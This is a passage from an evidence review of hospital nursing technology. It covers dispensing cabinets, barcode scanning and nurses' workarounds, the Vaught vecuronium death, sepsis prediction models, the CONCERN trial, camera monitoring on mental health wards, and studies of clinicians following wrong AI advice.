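The 32-minute saving is a rough estimate because one observer followed one nurse a day for five days in each period. In the same hospital's intensive care unit, the cabinets did not change how nurses spent their time.

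Averages also hide queues. Suppose three nurses go to the cabinet at 8 a.m. and each needs 12 minutes. The third waits 24 minutes, even if the cabinet is unused for most of the morning. At King's College Hospital in London, queues delayed medicines until nurses could request drugs from a computer in the corridor before going to the cabinet. Dalby, Alazab and Chaudhry (2025), in *Qualitative analysis to explore the barriers and facilitators*, interviewed 18 people about introducing the cabinets there. One said the planning should have involved more of the people who use the cabinets every day. Only three of the 18 were nurses, and two of those were on the project team.

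Jung and colleagues advise hospitals to be cautious about cutting posts to pay for cabinets, because the cabinets create new tasks. On the Taiwanese wards, for example, a manager who had cut nursing hours in advance, expecting the usual savings, would have left the remaining nurses with more work per patient and less time to do it.

### Scanning at the bedside

The evidence that barcode scanning prevents errors is stronger. In *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (Poon et al., 2010), observers watched nurses give 14,041 doses at an American teaching hospital that was introducing scanners together with an electronic medication record. Excluding doses given early or late, the error rate was 11.5% on units without the system and 6.8% on units with it. The rate of errors that two clinicians judged potentially harmful was 3.1% without the system and 1.6% with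 it.

Errors in copying orders fell from 6.1% to zero because the electronic record removed the need to copy them. The scanner was probably the main safeguard against wrong drugs and wrong patients, but the study didn't test the scanner and the record separately. It also counted errors that could have caused harm and didn't measure how many patients were harmed.

*Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* (Eze, Marufu and colleagues, 2025) combined 14 studies of ways to reduce nurses' medication errors, from training courses to software. On average, the odds of an error were 30% lower with these interventions, and the largest reductions came with technologies such as scanners and connected infusion pumps. But the studies differed so much that the average is a poor basis for predicting the effect at any one hospital.

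The evidence on whether scanning saves time is less clear. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of interviews and observations, reports that the extra steps slowed people down, though scanning could also be quicker than working on paper.

### Wristbands on the door frame

Scanning prevents errors only if nurses scan the drug they are about to give and the patient receiving it. For *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) observed and interviewed staff at five American hospitals and identified 15 kinds of workaround, or ways of bypassing the system's intended steps. Nurses stuck copies of patients' wristband barcodes on door frames, carts and supply cupboards, or wore them on their belts. Some scanned one tablet twice instead of scanning two tablets. Others left a bulky computer cart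 in the corridor, where they couldn't see its warning that they had the wrong patient.

Scanning a copied wristband on the door defeats the check on the patient's identity, because the computer confirms only that the drug is meant for the patient whose barcode was scanned. If another patient is in the bed, the nurse still sees a match and the record shows a correct scan.

Koppel and colleagues list 31 causes of nurses bypassing barcode scanning, few of which involve laziness. Patients had chewed or soaked their wristbands, batteries died, and wireless connections dropped. Sometimes the pharmacy sent two 20-milligram tablets when the system would accept only a single 40-milligram tablet. Some nurses didn't want to wake a sleeping patient, and others said they were too short-staffed to have time to scan. Some also stopped reading the label because they wrongly trusted the scanner to catch any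 mistake.

Over one month at four of the hospitals, nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of medicines. In 77% of those overrides, they reported only that the barcode wouldn't scan. In another 16%, the drug's barcode was missing or unreadable. If nurses reported accurately, nearly all of these overrides followed a failed scan rather than a warning about the wrong drug.

Frequent scanning failures make it easier for nurses to dismiss a real warning. Suppose that in every 1,000 doses, 100 don't scan properly although the drug is right, and five trigger an alert because the drug is wrong. A nurse who gets used to overriding the 100 failed scans may also override the five real alerts. Replacing batteries and reprinting labels would therefore make the warnings more effective as well as saving time.

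The override log also misses many workarounds, since scanning a wristband stuck to a door looks the same in the log as scanning one on a patient. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* describes how researchers observed nurses in four Dutch hospitals without telling them exactly what was being studied. Eze and colleagues report that these nurses used at least one workaround for 62.7% of 5,793 doses. The definitions differ, so this doesn't mean that Dutch nurses were six times as careless as American ones. But a hospital that looked only at its override log could easily believe that nearly all its nurses were scanning as intended.

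The odds of a workaround were 3.6 times as high between 6 and 10 p.m. as in the early morning. The study doesn't establish why, but wards often have fewer staff in the evening. If short staffing leads nurses to skip scans, a hospital that cut nurses because it had scanners would make the scanners less effective at preventing errors.

Later research suggests that these problems have lasted. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes a study in which departures from the scanning rules were still widespread. It also describes the first nurse its author watched using a new barcode system. The label on the drug was smudged, so the nurse scanned a copy of the label from the ordering system, which meant the scan compared the order with itself rather than with the drug.

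### Versed and vecuronium

In December 2017, all of these safeguards failed or were missing for one patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. Charlene Murphey, 75, had been improving and needed a scan. She was claustrophobic, so she had a prescription for Versed, a sedative. RaDonda Vaught, a registered nurse who was training a new colleague, went to get it.

Vaught typed "VE" into the dispensing cabinet but didn't find Versed because it was listed under its generic name, midazolam, according to a case summary from the University of Florida (2022). She used the override, which gave her access to many more drugs, typed "VE" again and chose the first drug that appeared. It was vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing.

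She then overlooked or bypassed at least five warnings or pop-ups, according to court documents described in Michigan Public's *As a nurse faces prison for a deadly error, her colleagues worry* (2022). Versed is a liquid, but vecuronium is a powder that she had to mix. She later said she had assumed the hospital had bought an alternative product because of a drug shortage. The cap on the vial read "Warning: Paralyzing Agent". She looked for a barcode scanner in radiology, but the unit had none. She injected the drug and left. Murphey was brain-dead within 30 minutes, according to The Vanderbilt Hustler, the university's student newspaper, and died on 27 December.

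Vaught admitted the mistake immediately. The hospital fired her on 3 January 2018 and reached a settlement that barred Murphey's family from discussing the death, according to a timeline from UTCLE, a provider of legal training. KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death* reports that the hospital told the medical examiner Murphey had died of natural causes, and didn't report the error to regulators, though the law required it to. The authorities learned of the error from an anonymous tip that October. The state nursing board later revoked Vaught's licence. On 25 March 2022, a jury convicted her of gross neglect of an impaired adult and criminally negligent homicide, a lesser charge than the reckless homicide that prosecutors had sought.

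### Negligence or routine?

Prosecutors treated the override as reckless and said that Vaught had ignored repeated warnings. ICD10monitor's *Experts Pile on the Case of Convicted Nurse* accepts that the hospital's managers may share the blame, but points out that none of them prepared and gave the drug. The label is stronger evidence against Vaught than the override. To fill the syringe, she had to put a needle through a cap with a warning on it, and reading a drug's name before injecting it is one of a nurse's most basic tasks. She also left the patient just after giving what she thought was a sedative.

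Her defenders say that the hospital had made overrides normal. Vaught told the nursing board, "Overriding was something we did as part of our practice every day." She said that Murphey's care alone had required at least 20 overrides in three days. An upgrade to the health records was causing delays at the cabinets, and she said the hospital had told nurses to use overrides to get around them. A former colleague who testified for the prosecution confirmed the delays. The hospital's medication safety officer testified that the problem had ended weeks earlier. Even if it had, nurses might well have kept using overrides out of habit.

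The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a non-profit that collects reports of drug errors, blames how the hospital had set up its system. ISMP's *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict* (2022) points out that doctors could still place orders under the brand name Versed, which was discontinued in 2003, and that nurses couldn't search for brand and generic names together. The cabinet released a paralysing drug after Vaught typed just two letters, although ISMP had warned about such drugs a year earlier. Nurses elsewhere had already made the same mistake, typing "VE" for Versed and taking vecuronium. State health officials concluded that Vanderbilt carried a "heavy burden of responsibility", but they took action only against Vaught.

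Both accounts can be true. Routine overrides explain why Vaught saw nothing risky in using one, but they don't fully explain why she missed the label. But ISMP had received reports of other nurses missing or misunderstanding the same warning on the cap, so Vanderbilt had reason to expect the same mistake. Whether Vaught fell below the standard of a competent nurse matters for her licence, but asking which change would have stopped the injection is more useful for protecting future patients.

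A barcode scanner in radiology would have compared vecuronium with the order for midazolam (Versed) and raised an alert, and Vaught was apparently looking for a scanner. Searching for "VER" would also have excluded vecuronium, but not verapamil, a heart drug. Two years later, another nurse took verapamil instead of Versed after an override and a search with only the first few letters. Four letters would separate all three drugs. Manufacturers have since let hospitals require five, but Michigan Public reported in 2022 that not all hospitals did.

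ISMP also fears that the conviction will discourage nurses from reporting their errors. That would make it harder to study the technology, because much of the research on cabinets counts reported errors. If fear led nurses to report half as many errors, the error rate would appear to halve even if the cabinets had prevented none.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Dispensing cabinets and barcode scanners apply fixed rules to a known order. If the barcode on a vial doesn't match the order, the nurse can check the label in seconds. When an AI model rates a patient's risk of sepsis as low, the nurse has no similarly quick check. She has to examine the patient and form her own opinion, which is the work the model was supposed to reduce.

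Fixed rules are also easier to repair than AI software. Once ISMP knew that nurses were confusing Versed with vecuronium, requiring them to type more letters of a drug's name could prevent that mistake at every hospital that adopted the change. Software that drafts notes can omit a drug from one note and invent a symptom in another, and no rule written in advance can catch every such error. Retraining the model may remove one mistake and introduce another. A hospital has to keep checking samples of AI output, but it can test a cabinet's search rule once and expect it to work the same way next year.

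AI could in principle catch errors that the older devices can't, such as a correctly scanned antibiotic that is wrong for the patient's infection. But preventing the error in Murphey's case would have taken only a simple rule that nobody can withdraw a paralysing drug for a patient who isn't on a ventilator, except in an emergency. Hospitals that still lack such rules can probably prevent some deaths more cheaply by adding them than by adopting a new AI model.

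How staff responded to dispensing cabinets and scanners is a better guide to AI assistants than how the machines performed. In *Automated dispensers need personal attention* (2000), Hedy Cohen, a nurse at ISMP, said that nurses using cabinets "tend to think that because it's automated, it's right", and pointed out that a person fills the drawers. Staff may well trust fluent text from a computer in the same way, a problem called automation bias. Nurses are also likely to work around AI tools that interrupt them for no good reason, as they did with scanners that wouldn't scan. Hospitals will still need a fast way to treat patients without the software, like the one Del Beccaro's hospital kept for emergency drugs.

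Hospitals will find it harder to learn from overrides of AI than from overrides of barcode alerts. If a nurse overrides a barcode alert, someone can check the vial afterwards to see whether the alert was correct. But if a model gives a patient a 30% chance of deteriorating, the nurse disagrees, and the patient recovers, that doesn't prove the model wrong, because a 30% risk means about seven in ten such patients won't deteriorate. To judge the model, the hospital would have to follow many patients with the same score and see whether about 30% got worse. Even then, nurses who act on the warnings may prevent some of the deterioration, which would make an accurate model seem to raise too many alarms.

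## Can AI watch over patients and advise them safely?

A barcode scanner can check a drug against the doctor's order, but software that watches patients has no such order to check against and has to infer from incomplete data whether someone is getting worse. Software that advises patients also has to pick up on what they haven't mentioned. The evidence on watching is much better than the evidence on advising, and includes a large randomized trial.

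### From chart to alert

At Duke University's hospitals, an AI model monitors patients on step-down units, who need more care than an ordinary ward provides but less than intensive care. Every 20 minutes, it uses new data from each patient's record to recalculate the risk that the patient will deteriorate within 12 hours, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation.

Other early warning systems work in much the same way. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model at three hospitals in the Boston area. It produces an alert in these steps:

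1. Epic trains the model on the records of past patients, some of whom developed sepsis. The model consists of many small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the errors left by the ones before it.
2. Every 15 minutes, the model gives each current patient a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 40 doesn't mean a 40% chance of sepsis.
3. The hospital chooses a threshold, such as 25.
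4. When a patient's score reaches the threshold, staff get an alert. Someone then has to decide whether the patient needs an examination, blood tests or antibiotics.

A lower threshold catches more sick patients but raises more false alarms. Researchers describe this trade-off with two measures. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the model flags in time. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who develop sepsis.

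### Why most alarms are false

Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the 31,951 hospital stays that Tuttle and colleagues studied. With a threshold of 25, the model flagged 62% of the stays with sepsis and raised no alarm in 87.6% of the others. For every 1,000 stays, that works out roughly as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 20 | 120 | 140 |
| No alert | 13 | 847 | 860 |
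| Total | 33 | 967 | 1,000 |

Only about one flagged patient in seven had sepsis. The model wrongly flagged 12% of the patients without sepsis, but there were so many of these patients that the false alarms far outnumbered the real cases. If a third of patients had sepsis, a model with the same sensitivity and false alarm rate would be correct for 71% of the patients it flagged.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure when the event is rare. This model was correct for roughly 87% of stays. A program that never raised an alert would have been correct for 96.7% of them, even though it would have missed every event.

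Nurses see an even lower success rate than one in seven, because the same patient can trigger repeated alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues judged the predictions hour by hour, sepsis followed within eight hours in only about 4% of cases where the score was above the threshold, or 24 false alerts for every true one. A nurse who spent five minutes on each would spend two hours on false alerts to find one case of sepsis. At that rate, three false alerts in a shift would use up the 15 minutes that speech software saved nurses in German care homes.

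Hospitals can silence further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. When the researchers simulated an eight-hour silence, the model did barely better than chance. They think early false alarms suppressed later, correct ones. The hospitals used Epic's general version of the model, which would probably have done better if Epic's software had adjusted it to their patients.

### Epic's sepsis model, old and new

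Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the first version of Epic's sepsis model, which the company released in 2018. In a test at Michigan Medicine published in 2021, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) while raising alerts in 18% of all hospital stays, according to the NHLBI, a US government research institute. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The model also treated antibiotics as a warning sign, so it could appear to predict an infection that a doctor had already started treating.

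The second version is better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, setting the thresholds so that each caught 60% of sepsis cases. Between 13% and 26% of the patients that the new version flagged had sepsis, depending on the health system, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. The new version typically caught cases between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics or the relevant tests. That could be early enough to help patients, but the study didn't measure whether more of them survived.

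The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. The new version isn't reliable during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded anyone who developed sepsis in that time without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan, so the model gave a useful warning in only about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

A hospital can't simply copy another's settings. To catch 60% of cases, one health system needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37.

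TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a 2026 review of 22 outside tests of Epic's prediction models. The sepsis model averaged 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and most of the models did worse than Epic had reported. Epic replied that most of the tests used its first-generation models. That is a fair defence of the new sepsis model, but Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 health care organizations were still using the original in August 2025.

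### A model that reads nurses' worry

The most encouraging result comes from a model that analyses what nurses do. A nurse may notice that a patient has become slightly pale, or that his blood pressure takes longer than usual to recover after she turns him in bed. She then tends to check him more often than hospital policy requires and to add comments to his chart. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* reports that other staff rarely look at those comments.

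The CONCERN early warning system looks for such patterns, including how often and when nurses assess patients. It updates its estimate every hour and shows a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name on the list that nurses and doctors see when they log in. They can click the icon to see what its color is based on, but it doesn't interrupt them.

*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) tested the system at four hospitals in the northeastern United States. The researchers randomly assigned 37 hospital units to show the system's icon and 37 to carry on as usual, for a year at each site. They left out patients who had asked not to be resuscitated. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in April 2025.

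| | With CONCERN | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 33,024 | 27,869 |
| Deaths | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) |
| Unexpected transfers to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) |
| Average stay | 6.6 days | 7.2 days |

After adjustment for patient differences, the hazard of death was 36% lower with CONCERN (margin of error 22% to 47%). The hazard of an unexpected transfer to intensive care was 25% higher, which makes sense if the icon led staff to move patients there in time to help them. The trial found no clear difference in cardiac arrests or readmissions. The paper reports that stays were 11.2% shorter, but its averages imply about 9%.

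It would be extraordinary if a coloured icon prevented a third of deaths. The difference is four deaths per 1,000 stays, almost as large as the five per 1,000 surgical patients that Aiken and colleagues attributed to nurses caring for eight patients instead of four. By chance, the usual-care group also had 12 intensive care units and the CONCERN group had nine, though the researchers adjusted for time in intensive care.

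The way the researchers counted deaths could also have exaggerated CONCERN's benefit. They recorded only the first serious event in each stay, so a patient who went to intensive care unexpectedly and died there counted as a transfer, not a death. The adjusted figures imply roughly 100 fewer deaths and 100 more transfers with CONCERN. The counting method could explain the whole benefit only if most of those additional transferred patients later died, but a count of all deaths in each group would be more convincing.

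The model's developers ran the trial themselves, with public funding. The trial is still the best evidence that an early warning system can save lives, and other researchers should try to repeat it. NEJM Journal Watch points out that systems based on vital signs and laboratory tests have had mixed results.

### Fewer checks, weaker warnings

CONCERN depends on nurses having time to act on their worries. Suppose a nurse records a stable patient's vital signs three times a shift, but records them six times for a patient she is worried about. Her hospital raises her load from five patients to seven, and she can manage only three checks per patient. The worrying patient's chart now looks like the others' charts, so his icon may stay green. Managers would see fewer warnings and could easily conclude that the ward had become safer.

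Other technology could weaken the signal too. If a sensor recorded every patient's pulse each hour, frequent readings would no longer mean that a nurse was worried. Software that drafts notes might add comments to every chart. The developers could retrain the model on the new records, but those records would still lack the information from any checks that nurses didn't make.

No trial has tested this by deliberately cutting nurses' observations, and it would be hard to justify one. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* quotes Rossetti as saying that the system "would not work without the decisions and expert opinions of nurses' data inputs". But CONCERN still seemed to help in the trial, which ran between 2020 and 2022, when hospitals everywhere were short of staff. Ordinary shortages apparently don't make it useless, though the trial wasn't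 designed to compare well-staffed units with understaffed ones.

A hospital that used CONCERN to justify having fewer nurses would therefore reduce the information CONCERN relies on. This also applies, to a lesser extent, to models that use vital signs, because someone still has to measure them on most wards.

### Nurses who screen the alerts

At Kaiser Permanente's hospitals in northern California, alerts from a model called Advance Alert Monitor go first to specially trained nurses working elsewhere. *What do we do after the pilot is done?* (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020) describes how the remote nurse reads the patient's chart and contacts a nurse on the hospital's rapid response team, and they review the case together. The hospital nurse then talks to a doctor about whether to step up treatment or, for some patients, to discuss palliative care. Afterwards, the remote nurse keeps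 checking the chart to make sure the agreed steps happen.

These are a kind of virtual nurse, but they read charts instead of talking to patients by video. They work around the clock and handle about 16,000 alerts a year from 21 hospitals, about two per hospital per day. A rapid response team can handle that number, and ward nurses don't have to sort through the false alarms themselves.

Kaiser's researchers compared patients whose alerts reached staff to similar patients at hospitals that hadn't yet introduced the system. Within 30 days of an alert, 15.8% of patients with the system died, compared with 20.4% of those without it, according to TechTarget. Kaiser didn't assign hospitals at random, so other improvements may account for some of the difference.

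Paulson and colleagues report that Kaiser also standardized the staffing of its rapid response teams, its procedures for rescuing patients and its palliative care. The evaluation can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of having more nurses looking for patients who were deteriorating. A hospital that bought a similar model without hiring anyone to screen its alerts would have little reason to expect the same result.

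RWJBarnabas, a New Jersey hospital group, drew a similar lesson from its own early warning system. One of its leaders told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that introducing the system had shown that the group needed a full response team at all hours. In both cases the technology complemented nurses, because the additional warnings created more work for people trained to answer them.

### Cameras on mental health wards

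Hospitals can also collect data without anyone visiting the patient. Half of England's mental health trusts, which run NHS services in an area, have used Oxevision, an infrared camera system now also called LIO. The camera sits high in the corner of a bedroom. Its software measures pulse and breathing rate, tracks movement and alerts staff to activity that may be dangerous.

Staff can't watch the video continuously. At Oxford Health, nurses see clear video when they check a patient's pulse and breathing, and blurred video when they respond to an alert. Both cut out after 15 seconds, and staff may not look more than twice in a row, according to Oxford Health's *Oxevision camera-sensors and the care in your room*.

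The clearest potential benefit is better sleep for patients. Staff on these wards have to check at night that patients are safe, and opening the door can wake them. After a six-month pilot on two wards, staff at a trust in Staffordshire thought that patients slept better and that their physical health was easier to monitor (North Staffordshire Combined Healthcare Trust's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient care* (2025)).

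*Exploring evidence regarding vision-based monitoring in inpatient mental health units* (2025), a review for England's health care regulator, the Care Quality Commission, cites reductions of 44% in bedroom self-harm and 48% in bedroom incidents involving ligatures. Most of this evidence comes from one study. The figures cover only bedrooms, so they would not include any self-harm that moved elsewhere on the ward. One trust also reported 26% less use of restraint in four psychiatric intensive care units. The review drew on 68 documents and 11 interviews, many of them from people with a stake in the argument. Some patients' accounts suggested that the cameras could make self-harm more likely.

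A separate review requested by NHS England found that current evidence doesn't support using surveillance technology on mental health wards to improve safety, improve care or cut costs.

### What patients and families object to

Many patients have described the cameras as "intrusive, undignified, dehumanising and traumatising", according to evidence reported in the BBC's *Grave concerns over patient safety system in mental health units*. A bedroom camera can be especially frightening for someone who already believes people are watching them.

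The other main objection is that staff look at the screen instead of the patient. *A long wait for answers*, an account of an inquest by the law firm Ison Harrison, describes the death of Nicky Markham, whom nobody had physically checked for many hours overnight. The inquest heard that Oxevision is meant to supplement physical checks and doesn't sound an alarm if a patient stops breathing. Staff were supposed to go and look at him when they couldn't get a reading of his vital signs, but didn't do so consistently.

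A missing reading could mean that the patient is moving, that a blanket is in the way, or that the patient has no pulse. Someone therefore needs to enter the room every time a reading is missing, which is hardest on a night shift with few staff. If harmless failures are common, staff will learn to ignore missing readings, just as nurses learned to override barcodes that wouldn't scan.

The Lampard Inquiry, a public inquiry into more than 2,000 deaths of people under the care of mental health services in Essex, has spent much of 2026 on the Oxevision camera system. It asked several trusts for evidence to compare their use of the cameras with the Essex trust's (*Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence*, 2026). In October, lawyers for bereaved families urged it to recommend suspending the cameras across England, according to EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend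 Oxevision Suspension* (2026). The manufacturer says the system has helped staff respond to safety incidents. The cameras could both help and harm, because they may alert staff to one patient's ligature while giving them an excuse not to visit another patient.

### The NHS rules on cameras

NHS England's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care* (February 2025) require staff to seek consent from any patient able to give it. If a patient can't consent, someone with legal authority may decide for them, or staff must follow a formal process to decide what is in the patient's best interests. Trusts must not apply the technology to everyone on a ward by default.

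Under the principles, hospitals should never use such technology as a "solution" to low staff numbers by reducing the time that staff need to spend with patients. If a tool is supposed to free up time, the hospital should test whether it does and whether staff then spend that time with patients. Few of the American contracts and laws on AI in nursing require anything so specific. CQC's *Brief guide*, which its inspectors use, also says that cutting staff shouldn't be the aim.

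But a hospital can introduce cameras for a good reason and later leave posts unfilled. NSUN, a network of people who have used mental health services, complains that trusts are not obliged to follow the principles (NSUN). The charity Rethink Mental Illness wants trusts to pause their use of Oxevision until they can show that they follow them. That seems reasonable because the evidence of benefit is weak, but a trust would need to plan for more night checks before switching the cameras off.

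### AI that talks to patients

A false alarm from a sepsis model usually takes up a few minutes of a nurse's time, but bad advice from an AI caller can reach the patient directly. Suppose a woman who has just started a blood thinner tells the AI that her stomach is a bit upset. A good nurse would ask whether her stools had turned black, which can be a sign of bleeding. If the AI tells her to eat something plain and rest, she may not ring anyone else.

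Hippocratic AI, whose agents phone patients for hospitals, has tested them by having licensed nurses and doctors pose as patients and judge the conversations. This is a sensible way to begin, because a clinician can act out a heart attack without endangering anyone and knows what the agent should have said. But the company organized these tests of its own product, and clinicians may be too easy to talk to. They know which symptoms matter and can describe them clearly, while a real patient may be deaf, embarrassed or confused by the infection the agent is supposed to detect.

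The error rate in such a test also depends on which calls it includes. Suppose one real call in 200 involves an emergency. An agent that missed every emergency but handled all the other calls perfectly would be right 99.5% of the time. A sepsis program that never raises an alert can look accurate for the same reason. Testers should report sensitivity to emergencies separately and have nurses take the same simulated calls for comparison. Ideally, the clinicians who score the transcripts wouldn't know which came from nurses and wouldn't work for the company.

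Very rare errors are hard to find by testing. If clinicians review 3,000 calls and find no dangerous advice, the true rate could still be about one in 1,000. At that rate, a company would give dangerous advice in about 1,000 of every million calls. Someone would have to follow patients up after the calls to learn how many came to harm, because the number of conversations a company has used in training doesn't show this.

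### Passing the call to a nurse

An AI caller is safer if it hands difficult calls to a human, but it can only hand over the calls it recognizes as difficult. This involves the same trade-off as setting a threshold for alerts. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 calls, 20 of which need a nurse. If it hands over 100 calls, including 18 of the 20, its sensitivity is 90% and its positive predictive value is 18%. At ten minutes each, the 100 calls take a nurse almost 17 hours. If the AI hands over only 30 calls to save the nurse's time, it will probably miss more of the patients who need a nurse.

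Someone also has to answer the transferred call, even in the evening, when a clinic may have no nurse on duty. If a test ends when the agent says it will transfer the call, the call is counted as a success even if the patient then waits on hold and gives up. The safety of the service depends on the whole process, including how much of the earlier conversation the nurse can see.

The number of completed calls and patients' satisfaction with them don't measure safety, since a patient may be happy with reassurance that is wrong. A better test would randomly assign real patients to an AI call, a nurse's call or the hospital's usual care. Researchers independent of the company would then check how many patients in each group took medicines wrongly, needed emergency care or died.

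Without that kind of evidence, hospitals have more reason to trust AI with reminders and questionnaires before surgery than with advice on new symptoms. A nurse can spot an incomplete questionnaire and ring the patient before the operation, but if an AI caller dismisses a serious symptom, staff may not find out until the patient arrives by ambulance.

### What needs someone in the room

Software is well suited to the parts of patient surveillance that produce regular data, and it can do them more often than nurses can. It can recalculate a patient's risk from new blood results as reliably at 4 a.m. as at noon. A camera can measure a patient's breathing without waking them, and a phone agent can ask hundreds of people about their symptoms in one evening.

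Much of what a nurse notices becomes data only if she is there to record it. She may feel that a patient's skin is clammy, smell an infected wound, or realize that he is answering questions correctly but more slowly than yesterday. Better sensors may eventually pick up some of these signs. CONCERN already uses them, but only after a nurse has noticed and reacted to them.

A faster alert also helps only if someone is close enough to catch a patient who is about to fall, clear a blocked airway or remove a ligature. Staff are also needed to sit with a patient who is frightened by the camera in his room.

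The woman in Ghaferi's account had normal vital signs on the evening she first vomited blood. CONCERN might still have turned her icon red if a worried nurse had kept checking on her, but a doctor would then have had to stop the blood thinner and order blood tests.

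## Do nurses catch AI's mistakes and keep their skills?

When people worry about AI's mistakes, hospitals usually promise that a nurse will make the final decision. This protects patients only if the nurse can recognize when the software is wrong and act on that judgment. To do so, nurses need time to check, information that doesn't come from the tool, the skill to judge what they see, and permission to disagree.

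Any of these can be missing. A nurse who compares an AI-drafted note with an AI-written summary of the same chart has no independent information, however long she spends on it. A new nurse may have the time and the chart but not know which change matters. Permission depends on the hospital's rules and on who is legally responsible, and nurses may be unsure about both. In *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, Chinese emergency nurses understood what AI could do for triage but were vague about their own responsibilities when it is used.

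Even a nurse who has everything she needs can show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of mistake that result. In a commission error, a clinician follows bad advice despite information that contradicts it, as when a nurse signs a note listing a drug she knows the patient has stopped taking. In an omission error, a clinician fails to act because the software didn't prompt her, as when a nurse skips a visit to a patient whose icon is green.

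### The Ohio State experiment

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineering researchers at Ohio State University, tested how people respond to good and bad predictions about patients. They recruited 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases, looking at vital signs and laboratory results on a screen, and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. They did this under four conditions:

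- with no AI
- with an AI prediction, shown as the percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care
- with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data
- with both the prediction and the annotations

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

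Participants can do more than 100% worse because the researchers measured how well they distinguished emergencies from other patients. Suppose that without AI they rate emergencies at 7 on average and other patients at 4, a gap of three points. Doing 60% better would widen the gap to 4.8 points. Doing 100% worse would close it, and doing 120% worse would reverse it, so that participants worried slightly more about the other patients than about the emergencies.

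The participants could check the AI's predictions against the vital signs on the same screen. They also had the skill to do so, since the cases they misjudged after misleading predictions were ones that people handled easily without AI. Showing the AI's reasons didn't help much. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that participants followed wrong predictions even when the annotations beside the predictions didn't support them. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away".

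The experiment included only twelve licensed nurses, too few to show whether experienced nurses resist bad predictions better than students do. Participants also couldn't see the patients in person. The figures describe the best and worst predictions, not typical ones. If every prediction produced either the 60% gain or the 110% loss, AI would help on average as long as fewer than about a third were bad. But a hospital that looked only at the average would miss the harm to patients whom nurses would have judged correctly on their own.

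### Half of the wrong advice

A newer experiment had a higher proportion of working nurses. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 registered nurses and nine physicians to accept or reject AI advice on 21 fictional patients each. On average, participants trusted wrong recommendations about three-quarters of a point less than right ones on a seven-point scale, but they still accepted 50% of the wrong ones. They also rejected 16% of the right ones.

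The researchers deliberately made 11 of the 21 recommendations wrong, so the tool was much less accurate than any a hospital should buy. Participants were right 66% of the time, compared with 48% if they had accepted every recommendation, so their judgement helped. They came from an online panel that didn't verify their licences, and diagnosis is normally a doctor's job.

Half the participants had 45 seconds per case and the other half had no limit, yet both groups accepted wrong advice about equally often. The two groups saw different cases, so the comparison is rough. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, also found that time pressure didn't make people give in to wrong advice more often, though it seemed to make the damage worse. The evidence that rushing causes automation bias is therefore weaker than one might expect. But a short time limit at a computer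 is very different from working the tenth hour of a shift. A busy nurse may also have no time to look at the patient, and so have less information as well as less time to think.

Experience seems to help clinicians catch AI's mistakes. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, summarizes an experiment in which 223 doctors and nurses judged whether moisture had damaged the skin around a wound. Correct AI advice multiplied their odds of a right answer by about ten, while wrong advice made them less accurate. People with longer work experience were less likely to follow wrong advice. *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* suggests that the least qualified and experienced staff may gain most from AI but also accept its mistakes more readily.

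Even long experience doesn't fully protect clinicians from being misled by AI's mistakes, at least in radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

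### Reviewing what AI writes

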